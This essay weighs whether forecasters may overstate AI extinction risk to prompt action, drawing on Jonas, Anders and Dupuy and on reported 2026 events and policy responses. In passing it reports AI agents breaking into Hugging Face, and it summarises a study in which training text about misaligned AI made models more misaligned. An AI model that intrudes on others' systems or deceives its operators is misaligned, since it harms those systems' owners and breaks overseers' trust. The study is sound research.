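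Egan and Elga argue that you can reasonably regard someone else as an anti-expert, a person whose confident beliefs on a subject tend to be false, but can never reasonably regard yourself as one. If you are 95% sure that AI will kill everyone, you can be at most 5% sure that this belief is false. If the evidence persuades you that it is probably false, you no longer have the belief. According to Egan and Elga, the only stable response to evidence that you are an anti-expert is to suspend judgment. The forecaster with five prevented disasters therefore can't reasonably be sure that another will happen while believing that they are usually wrong when they are sure.

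Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, disputes this for real people, and argues that thinking of oneself as an anti-expert can sometimes make a person more rational. That may well be true of someone who can't shake off a strong feeling. A forecaster might wake up every morning certain of disaster, and judge better after remembering that no disaster followed the last five times. But thinking this way helps because it moves the forecaster towards a different estimate, and that estimate is the one to publish.

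The forecaster doesn't have to suspend judgment completely either. Five successful warnings are evidence that people respond well to warnings like those, so the forecaster should raise their estimate of the chance of a halt, by an amount that depends on how similar the cases are. A warning that persuaded a city to repair a bridge is weak evidence that another could persuade the US and China to stop building superintelligence.

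### Three numbers a forecaster might publish

Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by considering the world, not by examining your own mind. Neta starts from this observation in *The Puzzle of Transparency* to ask how people know what they believe. Evans's observation also gives a good test of sincerity. A sincere p(doom) is an answer to the question "Will AI kill everyone?", reached by thinking about AI, companies and governments. A forecaster who asks which number would have the best effect is answering a different question.

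The test is harder to apply when the forecast affects what governments do, because the forecaster must then account for their own announcement. In the example where announcing a risk of r leaves an actual risk of 0.9 − 0.4r, a forecaster might publish any of three numbers.

The 90% figure is an honest estimate of the risk if nobody hears the forecast. The forecaster believed it before planning to publish anything, but it becomes out of date on publication, when the risk falls to 54%. Readers who see only "90%" will naturally take it as the forecaster's present belief, so it is misleading without a label such as "if governments carry on as they would have without this warning".

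The risk is 64.3% with the effect of the forecast included. The forecaster believes this number before and after publication, and it is accurate without a label. But readers can't tell from it how much of the remaining 35.7% depends on their taking action. A forecaster who wants to be understood could also give the risk without the forecast's effect and explain the difference.

The risk is 90% if the forecaster keeps quiet and about 50% if the forecaster announces a higher number, such as 99%, so the forecaster doesn't believe the 99% figure on any assumption about who hears it. An honest label for that figure would have to read "I chose this number to frighten you", and readers who believed the label would ignore the number.

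Only a forecaster who publishes the 99% is insincere. A forecaster who publishes either of the other numbers can want governments to respond, and be delighted if they respond more strongly than expected, without misleading anyone who knows which risk the number describes. But in this example, publishing the 99% leads to the lowest risk of extinction.

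## The case for announcing catastrophe in order to prevent it

Philosophers defended alarming prophecies about nuclear war and the environment long before anyone asked whether to exaggerate the danger of AI. They agreed that a prophet of doom should hope to be wrong, but were less clear about whether he may predict a worse outcome than he believes will happen.

### Jonah's anger and Noah's ark

Jonah, the prophet in John Venn's example, was unhappy that his warning worked. In the Book of Jonah, God tells him to denounce Nineveh, and he runs away to sea. He later obeys, the people repent, and God spares them. Jonah is so angry that he asks to die, and he says he ran away because he knew God was merciful and would relent. God then grows a plant to shade him and kills it the next day. When Jonah is upset about the plant, God asks why He shouldn't care about a city of more than 120,000 people.

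According to Shores's *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks Jonah fled to avoid becoming a false prophet. But Nineveh belonged to Assyria, Israel's enemy, so Jonah may have wanted it destroyed. Either way he had his priorities wrong, since 120,000 lives matter more than a prophet's record. Jonah's message didn't include "unless you repent", even though he suspected that repentance would save the city, and God's rebuke doesn't settle whether prophets may say things they expect to be false.

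Günther Anders, a German Jewish philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb, retold the story of Noah to show how a prophet might get people to listen. Dupuy quotes his version in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Noah has warned of the flood for so long that nobody pays attention. He goes into the city in sackcloth and ashes, which custom allows only to someone mourning a child or a wife. A crowd asks who has died. He tells them that many people have died and that they themselves are the dead. When they ask when this happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." He has come to mourn them today because nobody will be left to do it the day after tomorrow. Then he goes to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help build an ark, so that what Noah said "may become false".

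The ark won't stop the flood, but it will disprove Noah's claim that nobody will survive. He can hardly have fully believed that claim if he was planning an ark. His costume is a more innocent trick because it only gets people to listen, which Anders thought they needed help to do. Soziopolis' *Panikmacher ein Ehrenwort* explains Anders's idea of a "Promethean gap", which is that people can now make things whose effects they can't imagine. Anyone can picture their own funeral, but an engineer can calculate that a bomb will kill a million people without being able to picture it.

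In *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (English translation 2019), Anders compares people living under the nuclear threat to the early Christians, who expected the world to end soon and had to explain why it hadn't. Each year without a nuclear war makes the threat easier to dismiss, and he wanted to stop people from concluding that war would never come because it hadn't come yet. He expected the danger to be permanent because nobody can unlearn how to build the bomb.

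Anders is right that survival doesn't prove safety, but it is some evidence of it. If the risk of nuclear war were 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one for thirty years would be only 4%, so thirty years without nuclear war are strong evidence against that estimate. They are hardly evidence against an estimate of 1% a year, which gives a 74% chance of avoiding nuclear war for thirty years. Even at that lower risk, the chance of nuclear war within a century is 63%. A prophet who follows Anders can therefore keep warning, but may have to lower the estimated risk.

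Mackowitz (2017) objects that Anders criticizes hopeful people for their lethargy while stirring up fears that are just as paralyzing. But in the parable, frightened people come to Noah and offer to work. It helps that he has something for them to build. If he had given the same speech without a plan, they might have gone home to wait.

### Jonas's priority for the bad forecast

Hans Jonas, a friend of Anders from their student days, made the best-known case for prophecies of doom in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) sets out his argument. Technology's effects reach further than anyone can predict, and the stakes may include the survival of humanity, so people should give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". This rule rests on the axiom that nobody may gamble with "the existence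 or the essence of man as a whole". The word "essence" covers disasters that people would survive, such as biotechnology that distorted human nature.

Jonas also thought people have to learn to be afraid. Most of us fear a violent death without being taught to, but we don't naturally fear for people who will live two centuries from now. With his "heuristics of fear", Jonas asks us to imagine what technology might do to them, let the thought frighten us, and notice what we can't bear to lose. Magnus Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, argues that when Jonas says people "ought" to feel this fear, he means more than that it would be fitting, useful or admirable. This matters for forecasters because, if usefulness were the only standard, they could justify any number that frightened people.

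Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, since "to have been wrong may have been their merit". The "may" matters because a false alarm earns no such credit. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, interprets Jonas as saying that prediction has a practical purpose, not a theoretical one, and that calling the doomsayers one-sided therefore misses the point.

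But practical people need accurate predictions. Suppose engineers think that a dam has a 2% chance of failing this week, and that 10,000 people would drown if it did. The 200 expected deaths are reason enough to evacuate the valley, so the engineers can recommend evacuation without claiming that the chance is 50%. Announcing the higher figure could even lead to more deaths. If a second dam had a 20% chance of failing and its engineers also announced 50%, the authorities wouldn't know which valley to evacuate first. Jonas's rule supports more caution at a given probability, but it doesn't justify announcing a higher probability than the evidence supports.

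Critics often confuse planning for the worst case with believing it will happen. Bolz, in *Die Avantgarde der Angst*, complains that the heuristics of fear instructs people always to assume the worst case. But a builder who designs a roof for the worst storm in a century doesn't believe that the storm will come this winter. Jonas asks for this kind of assumption, although he invites the confusion when he defends his one-sidedness by citing Aristotle's advice to lean away from whichever fault you are more likely to commit. That advice is sensible for habits, but applied to a probability it would mean announcing 40% because other people say 5%, when the evidence supports 20%.

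A more serious problem arises when every option could end in catastrophe. Dupuy's *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* gives the example of nanotechnology, which he thinks will probably help people replace fossil fuels with solar energy but is just as likely to create enormous new dangers. If we give priority to the bad forecast about developing it, we should stop, but if we give priority to the bad forecast about going without it, we should carry on.

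Jonas can't answer that refraining is always permitted, because the disaster he feared most would come about if people let things "take their present course". The same conflict appears in his own book, where he suggests that an ecological crisis might require a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny". Such a tyranny could protect humanity's existence while endangering its essence, and his axiom forbids gambling with either. Kerry Whiteside accuses him of "ecoauthoritarianism" for such passages. Dinneen replies that Jonas describes the tyranny to frighten readers into cutting back voluntarily, before anyone has to force them. This may clear him of wanting a tyranny, but it leaves open what a government should do if voluntary restraint fails.

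Decision theorists have found similar trouble with the precautionary principle, which Jonas's book helped to inspire. The principle holds, roughly, that people shouldn't wait for certainty before acting against a grave danger. Martin Peterson showed that some precise versions of it are inconsistent with other criteria for making decisions. Defenders answered that the principle is meant for cases where nobody knows the probabilities or where people can't compare the things at stake on a single scale. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's result to those cases.

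The obvious fix is to compare the dangers. If developing nanotechnology carried a 1% risk of catastrophe and not developing it carried a 5% risk of an equally bad one, we should develop it. But this comparison requires at least rough probabilities, which Jonas thought nobody had, and an inflated forecast of either danger could reverse the conclusion.

### Dupuy's fixed future

Dupuy took up Jonas's project in a 2002 book, published in English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022), and called his version "enlightened doomsaying". He was concerned with new technologies as well as the environment. His essay on rational choice cites the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species. *Living with Uncertainty*, an essay on nanotechnology, mentions the mathematician John von Neumann's prediction that the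 builders of automata would soon be helpless before their own creations.

Dupuy starts from the claim that people fail to act because they don't believe what they already know. He notes that governments generally wait for a catastrophe to happen before treating it as possible. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914, war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. Successful prevention deepens this disbelief, because a disaster that never happens still looks impossible, and the effort to prevent it then looks wasted.

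One piece of his evidence supports a different remedy. He cites an English researcher's finding that communities acknowledge a risk only to the extent that they think it can be solved. If so, a forecaster who wants people to believe in a danger should show them what they can do about it, as Noah did, and making the disaster seem more inevitable could backfire.

Dupuy instead blames the way we think about time. We normally picture the future as a branching tree, a view he calls "occurring time". In this picture, a warning describes a branch that people can avoid. He accepts that such warnings aren't paradoxical, and gives the example of Bison Futé, the French traffic service, which tells drivers how bad the roads will be if they don't change their plans. But he argues that a catastrophe on one branch among many doesn't feel real enough to make anyone act.

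His alternative is "projected time", in which the future is fixed and whatever doesn't happen was never possible. People act on their expectations of this future, and their actions bring it about. Prophets therefore have to find a fixed point, a future that will still come about after people hear of it. His favorite example is postwar French economic planning, which offered an image of the future that was attractive and believable enough for people to work towards it.

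A catastrophe can't play the same role. If people believed the prophecy and acted on it, the catastrophe wouldn't happen and the prophecy would be false. If they thought nothing could stop it, they would have no reason to act. Prevention also makes no sense in projected time, because it requires a disaster that could have happened but didn't.

Dupuy's solution is to announce that people will prevent the catastrophe, "barring an accident". The accident has a very small probability, ε. He argues that deterrence works, with probability 1 − ε, only because it can fail. If ε were zero, the catastrophe would not be part of the future, so nobody would fear it and deterrence would stop working. He says that the fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, much as a particle in quantum mechanics can be in a combination of two states.

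Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, calls absurd the cruder idea often credited to him, that treating a catastrophe as certain gives us the best chance of avoiding it. He criticizes the French "collapsologists", such as Yves Cochet, who wrote in 2019 that globalized society was certain to collapse around 2030 and that people could change its course only marginally. Dupuy argues that such forecasts make disaster more likely by discouraging people, and that blithe optimism also makes it more likely. He wants the catastrophe to have as little weight in the prophecy as possible.

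In the earlier example's response function, announcing a risk of r left an actual risk of 0.9 − 0.4r, so announcing 1% would leave 89.6%. For 1% to be a correct announcement, hearing "1%" would have to alarm people into removing almost all of the danger. That is a lot to expect of people who, on Dupuy's account, ignore disasters they know are coming. Dupuy would reject the calculation, because he now says that a fixed future has no alternatives and so nobody can assign probabilities to it. But officials who hear the prophecy still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, which requires some idea of how likely the disaster is.

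Nuclear deterrence is the case that best fits Dupuy's argument. The Cold War came very close to nuclear war several dozen times. Robert McNamara, who was US defense secretary for part of it, concluded that "we lucked out". Dupuy suggests that the near misses also protected people by keeping them from getting used to the danger. His daughter took the daily Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before that service's next plane disappeared into the sea, and he writes that he is still shaken. If she had flown a year earlier, the disappearance would not have frightened him in the same way.

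Near misses probably do keep people alert, but relying on them is dangerous. If thirty crises each had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all of them was only about 21%.

### Whether Dupuy asks people to believe something false

Suppose a prophet says in 2030 that a catastrophe will necessarily have happened by 2050, but none happens by then. On Dupuy's account, as Shores reconstructs it, the statement was true in 2030 and became false in 2050, because the truth of claims about what is possible or necessary depends on when someone makes them. Roger Buck, discussing the wheat forecast, had denied that a prediction about a single event could change its truth-value in this way. On his more ordinary view, the prophet's statement was false from the start, and so was the belief of anyone who accepted it.

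Dupuy's bolder defense is that a theory of time needs to be consistent and useful but doesn't have to be true. He compares this to the mathematician Henri Poincaré's view that we choose a geometry for its convenience. The comparison doesn't help him much. Two surveyors can use different geometries for the same field and still agree about where the fence is, but people who believe a catastrophe is fixed expect a different future from people who believe it is avoidable, and may make different decisions about having children or saving money.

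Dupuy also describes a more democratic version, in which a whole group agrees to treat a future as fixed while knowing that it depends on what they do. Nobody has to believe anything false, just as a family can set the kitchen clock ten minutes fast without deceiving anyone. But people who know the clock is fast soon start subtracting the ten minutes. Dupuy calls the method a ruse when a lone prophet uses it, and says it works better when people don't realize they are part of it. So his scheme can avoid false beliefs only by losing some of the force that was supposed to make it better than an ordinary warning.

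Shores also objects that if 2050 arrives without a catastrophe, the prophet presumably has to announce a new date, and a list of missed dates would start to look like the branching time that Dupuy wanted to replace. Another of Shores's objections is that the scheme needs people to coordinate around a shared picture of the future, even though some of them profit from the danger. Shores recounts how five wealthy men invited the writer Douglas Rushkoff to speak about the future of technology, and one of them said he was building an underground bunker. The group took the catastrophe seriously, but they spent the next hour discussing how to protect themselves, specifically how to control their private guards after society collapsed.

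Benoît Pelopidas, another critic Shores discusses, doubts that people can properly fear a catastrophe unless they have lived through a severe one, the very experience the warning is meant to prevent. Dupuy's near misses partly answer this, since his daughter's flight frightened him without harming her. Pelopidas also worries that people who see no way to put the theory into practice will just hope for luck. Dupuy admits that the theory isn't a blueprint for political action.

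He also quotes a simpler position that makes his own unnecessary, though he doesn't seem to notice. The philosopher Karl Jaspers wrote in 1949 that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, while those certain of peace grow careless and drift into war. Jaspers thought that only people who see the danger and never forget it can act rationally. He asks people to believe that war is a real possibility, which they can do while holding the ordinary view that the future branches.

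### Overstating the danger on purpose

Jonas discussed deception more openly than most philosophers who defend warnings. He wrote that politicians might have to resort to Plato's "noble lie", a myth that rulers tell for the public good. He had in mind hopeful lies, such as promising a utopia to people who would otherwise refuse to consume less, rather than exaggerations of the danger. He called mass deception a "dangerous game" and thought it better to hope that "the grim truth can also inspire".

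Marianna Gensabella Furnari calls the noble lie self-contradictory, because it forces on people a responsibility that they are supposed to take up freely. Dinneen replies, as with the tyranny, that Jonas mentions the lie as a warning about what politics will become if people don't change. But if Jonas wrote passages for their effect, readers can't tell which of his other alarming claims he meant.

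The argument for overstatement is that saving lives can justify a lie. Most people would lie to a murderer to save one life, and under the earlier response function, announcing 99% instead of the honest 64.3% prevents about 1.1 billion expected deaths.

Overstating a risk can even leave the public better informed. If readers habitually halve alarming figures, a forecaster who believes the risk is 20% can announce 40%, and readers will believe 20%. But readers who take the figure at face value will believe 40%, and those who have heard about the doubling may halve the figure again and believe 10%.

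The comparison with the murderer also fails in that he has no right to know where his victim is hiding, while the public has a right to know how large a danger is before giving up money or freedom to reduce it. People who would accept rationing to avoid a 60% risk of disaster might reasonably refuse it for a 5% risk, and a forecaster who tells them 60% when the truth is 5% takes that choice away from them.

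A forecaster willing to do this needs to be very sure of the response function, including how people would react if they discovered the lie, since they might then ignore accurate warnings too. The 1.1 billion figure is based on the assumption that more alarm always produces more action. If Jaspers and Mackowitz are right, announcing 99% could instead persuade people to give up, which would raise the risk.

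Overstatement also misleads other experts. Suppose ten researchers each privately believe that a risk is 10%, but announce 50% to get the public's attention. Each then hears nine colleagues say 50% and may conclude that 10% was too low. People worried about other dangers can justify exaggeration in the same way. If those who fear pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids all inflate their figures by as much as they think will get a response, a government with a limited budget will spend it on the danger whose forecasters exaggerated the most.

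## Whether AI warnings prevent what they predict or bring it closer

A warning about AI can prevent a catastrophe only if people hear and believe it, enough of them want something done, governments then act, and their action lowers the risk. The earlier numerical examples combined most of these steps into one invented figure, a response strength of 0.5, so an announced risk of 90% gave a 45% chance of a halt.

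That figure looks too high when split into the four steps that lead from the warning to a halt. If all four were equally likely to succeed, each would need a probability of about 84% to give 0.5 overall. If instead the first three each had a 90% chance but governments had only a 5% chance of acting, the strength would be under 0.04, and announcing a risk of 90% would lower the actual risk only to 87.4%. Events since September 2026 look more like this second case.

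### How far the September warnings traveled

Jacob Coxon's resignation thread reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story in MPR News. The figure probably refers to views rather than people, since X counts a view each time somebody sees a post. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the count had passed 150 million by September 10. Three days later it was 169 million, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) by the blogger paddo. Leike had led alignment work at OpenAI and had also accused the company of neglecting safety, but his announcement drew only about six million views.

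The content of the warning can't explain that difference, because it was old. Ball (2026) points out in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the case in 2014 and that Stephen Hawking repeated it regularly. Ball suggests that Coxon's thread may have been a final straw. Forlini thinks it helped that the public was already worried about data centers and jobs, and that OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI going wrong. If so, the incidents of that summer contributed to anything the warnings achieved.

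Neither company commented immediately. But within five days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", as paddo notes, and published his first essay on slowing down.

### Whether hearing a warning changes minds

Polls that autumn found that the public was worried about AI. In the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on October 8, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

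Neither poll isolates the effect of the warnings. Axios observed in September that Americans were souring on AI over jobs and power bills long before extinction became a mainstream subject, so people who say AI is moving too fast may have those concerns in mind. The Quinnipiac question is closer to the subject of the warnings, but many respondents had also heard about the summer's break-ins. People can also be very concerned about a danger without wanting an international treaty to stop it.

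An experiment can separate these influences by randomly choosing who sees a warning. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms such as bias, as critics of extinction warnings had feared they would. Participants remained much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

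This is good evidence that a warning can change opinion, but weaker evidence about how long the change lasts. Readers in an experiment also give a headline their full attention for a moment, while Coxon's thread appeared alongside replies calling it an advertisement.

People who hear the whole argument may change their views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of identical surveys given before and after a talk and debate at Harvard in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. They had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. Some may also have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted.

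The survey asked about the risk from "unimpeded" AI development, so its answers are conditional forecasts. High conditional forecasts are ideal for campaigners to spread if they want a halt, because they make the danger look large but not inevitable.

The change also depended on how much people already knew. Among attendees with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. A public campaign can therefore persuade newcomers but have little effect on the specialists who advise ministers.

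Support for action had little room to grow. The share of attendees who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people in a group of 89. People can also call something a priority without giving anything up. A better test of support would be whether they would accept a halt that delayed new medicines, or how they voted.

### What governments and companies did

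Governments and companies responded quickly to the events of the summer and autumn, but almost none of their responses had legal force.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Legal force | Limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | September 23 | none unless enacted | permanent ban on superintelligence, pause on the most advanced systems |
| White House Accord | September 29 | none | none |
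| Paris Call | November 9 | none | none |
| Anthropic's training delay | announced November 30 | none | at least six weeks, for one model |
| Anthropic's waiting period | announced November 30 | none | 14 days after each frontier model |

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar came closest to what the people issuing the warnings wanted. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, it would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) adds that the department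 would have Cabinet rank.

The bill faced "long odds" from the start. A week after Coxon resigned, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found no agreement there about what to do, and Republicans controlled both chambers. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January. The new Congress will be friendlier, since Democrats won control in November and argue that the growth of AI demands action (Broadband Breakfast, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*, 2026). But President Trump has resisted stricter oversight and could veto a bill. Democrats also may not agree on a ban, since they had put forward many competing proposals by October (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

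Even if it became law, the bill would bind only people under American jurisdiction, so it would not be a worldwide halt. It might make one easier to negotiate by showing other countries that the United States was willing to stop.

Trump responded with a voluntary one-page pact, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". On the same day, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology. His administration also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his second essay. The hotline wouldn't slow AI development, but reporting accidents to each other would be a small start on the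 trust the two governments would need for a halt.

The Paris Call was international but committed its signatories to little. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

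In mid-September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune.

The only definite slowdown was at Anthropic. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

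How much of this to credit to the warnings is unclear. In his first essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He did not mention Coxon as a reason. Both companies had already paused some of their tests after the summer's incidents, and Anthropic had said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to MPR News. But a chief executive has an obvious motive not to credit a policy to an employee who has just resigned in protest, and 169 million views very likely put some pressure on a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

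The influence of insiders is easier to trace in Congress. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) describes how leading Democrats demanded new restrictions in November in direct response to reports of safety alarms inside AI companies. Two weeks after Coxon's thread, several AI company employees also did roughly what he had asked of his colleagues and publicly supported the Sanders–Casar bill. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks that "an existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the current course. The timing suggests that the thread may have influenced them, but they may have held these views for years and only lacked a bill to support.

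### Whether those responses lower the risk

No halt followed the warnings, so the last step in the chain depends on whether Anthropic's smaller measures make anyone safer. Olle Häggström, the critic who compared the company to a driver in fog, assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI will need six more generations to reach the dangerous level once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then delay AI from reaching that level by at most 84 days, because researchers can go on using the previous model while they wait.

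Parekh (2026) writes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, that would total 360 to 540 days. Amodei argued in his first essay that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. By his own estimate, the legal version might provide enough time, but the version Anthropic has adopted would not.

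Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, doubts that even the legal version would be enough. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would have to slow down together. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate a deal.

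They disagree mainly about how difficult alignment is, and the events of the autumn don't settle that question. If a year of careful work is enough to solve alignment, the warnings may have helped start something useful. If it takes a decade, the delay they have produced so far is too short to matter. If Nathan Lambert is right about the limits of self-improvement, there was very little risk of extinction in the first place.

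### How warnings can speed up the race

Investors may take an extinction warning mainly as a sign of AI's power. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This shows that a company can publish such a warning and still expect investors to buy. It isn't good evidence that Anthropic uses extinction warnings to attract investors, because American securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks.

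Investors did not seem alarmed by a slowdown either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the waiting period, according to Reuters figures that Parekh cites. The rise may have had other causes, and one morning's trading is only weak evidence against the theory that a company has to race at full speed to keep its shareholders happy.

Governments can draw the same lesson about power. Amodei accepts that AI could be catastrophic and still calls a pause undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The more powerful a government thinks superintelligence will be, the more it has to fear from a rival that builds it first. A warning that emphasizes power without mentioning any way to stop everyone at once could therefore strengthen the case for racing. Trump wants the United States to dominate AI, but he already held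 that view, and there is no sign that he got it from people forecasting extinction.

The best-documented way that warnings could bring the danger closer is by leading people to found new AI companies. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AI, had probably done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling a critic, but he was in a position to know why OpenAI was started. In 2021 some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, which has presented itself as the more careful company.

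Each new company gave the others another competitor. Anthropic defends itself by describing a "race to the top", in which a careful leader makes rivals copy its safety practices. But Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers the practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks they don't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

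This is the most serious evidence that warnings have backfired, but nobody can know what would have happened without the warnings. Google already owned DeepMind and had plenty of commercial reasons to build advanced AI. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the field might have moved more slowly, or other companies with less interest in safety might have taken their place.

There are reasons to suspect that AI warnings make people fatalistic, but it is hard to show. Altman's email contains a version of this fatalism, since he went from thinking that nobody could stop AI to wanting to build it himself. Forlini complains that Coxon's thread gave the public nothing to do, because it named no project to shut down and suggested no law, and that it was therefore more likely to create anxiety than change. The Harvard audience did not seem to give up, since nearly all of them still wanted to make the risk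 a global priority after raising their estimates of it. But they had just heard that the danger depends on people building superintelligence and that people can decide not to, two hopeful points that a frightened reader of X might miss.

A small increase in the danger could cancel out the benefit of the warnings. In the pessimistic version of the example at the start of this section, announcing 90% produces a halt with a probability of only 3.3%. If the announcement also sped up the race and raised the risk without a halt from 90% to 93%, the overall risk would be 90.3%, slightly higher than if the forecaster had said nothing. In the original example, where the announcement produces a halt 45% of the time, no amount of acceleration could do this, because the overall risk would be 59.5% even if extinction were certain without a halt. Somebody deciding whether to publish therefore needs to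 worry about acceleration mostly when a halt is unlikely, as it is on the evidence of 2026.

### Warnings as training text

Language models learn from large amounts of text, including text about AI. If much of the text about AI describes systems deceiving people and seizing power, a model might learn that AI systems behave this way, and then do the same.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Some received extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI, and others received extra documents about well-behaved AI. The researchers then measured how often the models favored misaligned behavior.

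The extra documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned. The documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Companies normally follow pretraining with post-training, which turns the raw model into a helpful assistant. Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them.

Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the evidence about investors or rival companies. But the models were small by current standards, and the documents were written for the experiment. An article calling for an international halt also differs from a story in which an AI deceives its operators, and novelists and filmmakers were writing such stories long before Hubinger gave his probability estimates. The experiment doesn't show how much a thread like Coxon's adds.

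It also points to a remedy that doesn't require anyone to keep quiet. Companies choose their training text, so they can leave out some of the alarming material or add examples of good behavior, and adding examples worked very well here. If researchers tried to protect future models by no longer publishing warnings, the public would lose information about a possible danger for a benefit that companies could get by editing their data.

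A warning that came true in this way would count as self-fulfilling only under a broad definition like Romanos's, because no person has to believe it or respond to it.

### The charge of marketing

According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or a "calculated dose of fear marketing" just before Anthropic sold its shares. The difference matters because the post could have been a blunder and still sincere.

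Ball makes the subtler accusation that the technology industry has spent years promoting the myth that a few brilliant men are creating something beyond ordinary comprehension, and now seems to believe it. On this account, the warners are sincere but wrongly treat their own importance as evidence. Ball is dismayed that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He has a point, since being good at pretraining doesn't make someone an authority on whether humanity will survive, and Coxon offered no data. But the warners' vanity doesn't show that their arguments about alignment are wrong.

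Money could also explain why companies would welcome a slowdown. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason may be how quickly Anthropic and OpenAI are spending their investors' money. A company that slows down alone loses ground, but companies that slow down together can save money and keep their positions. Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way for companies to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

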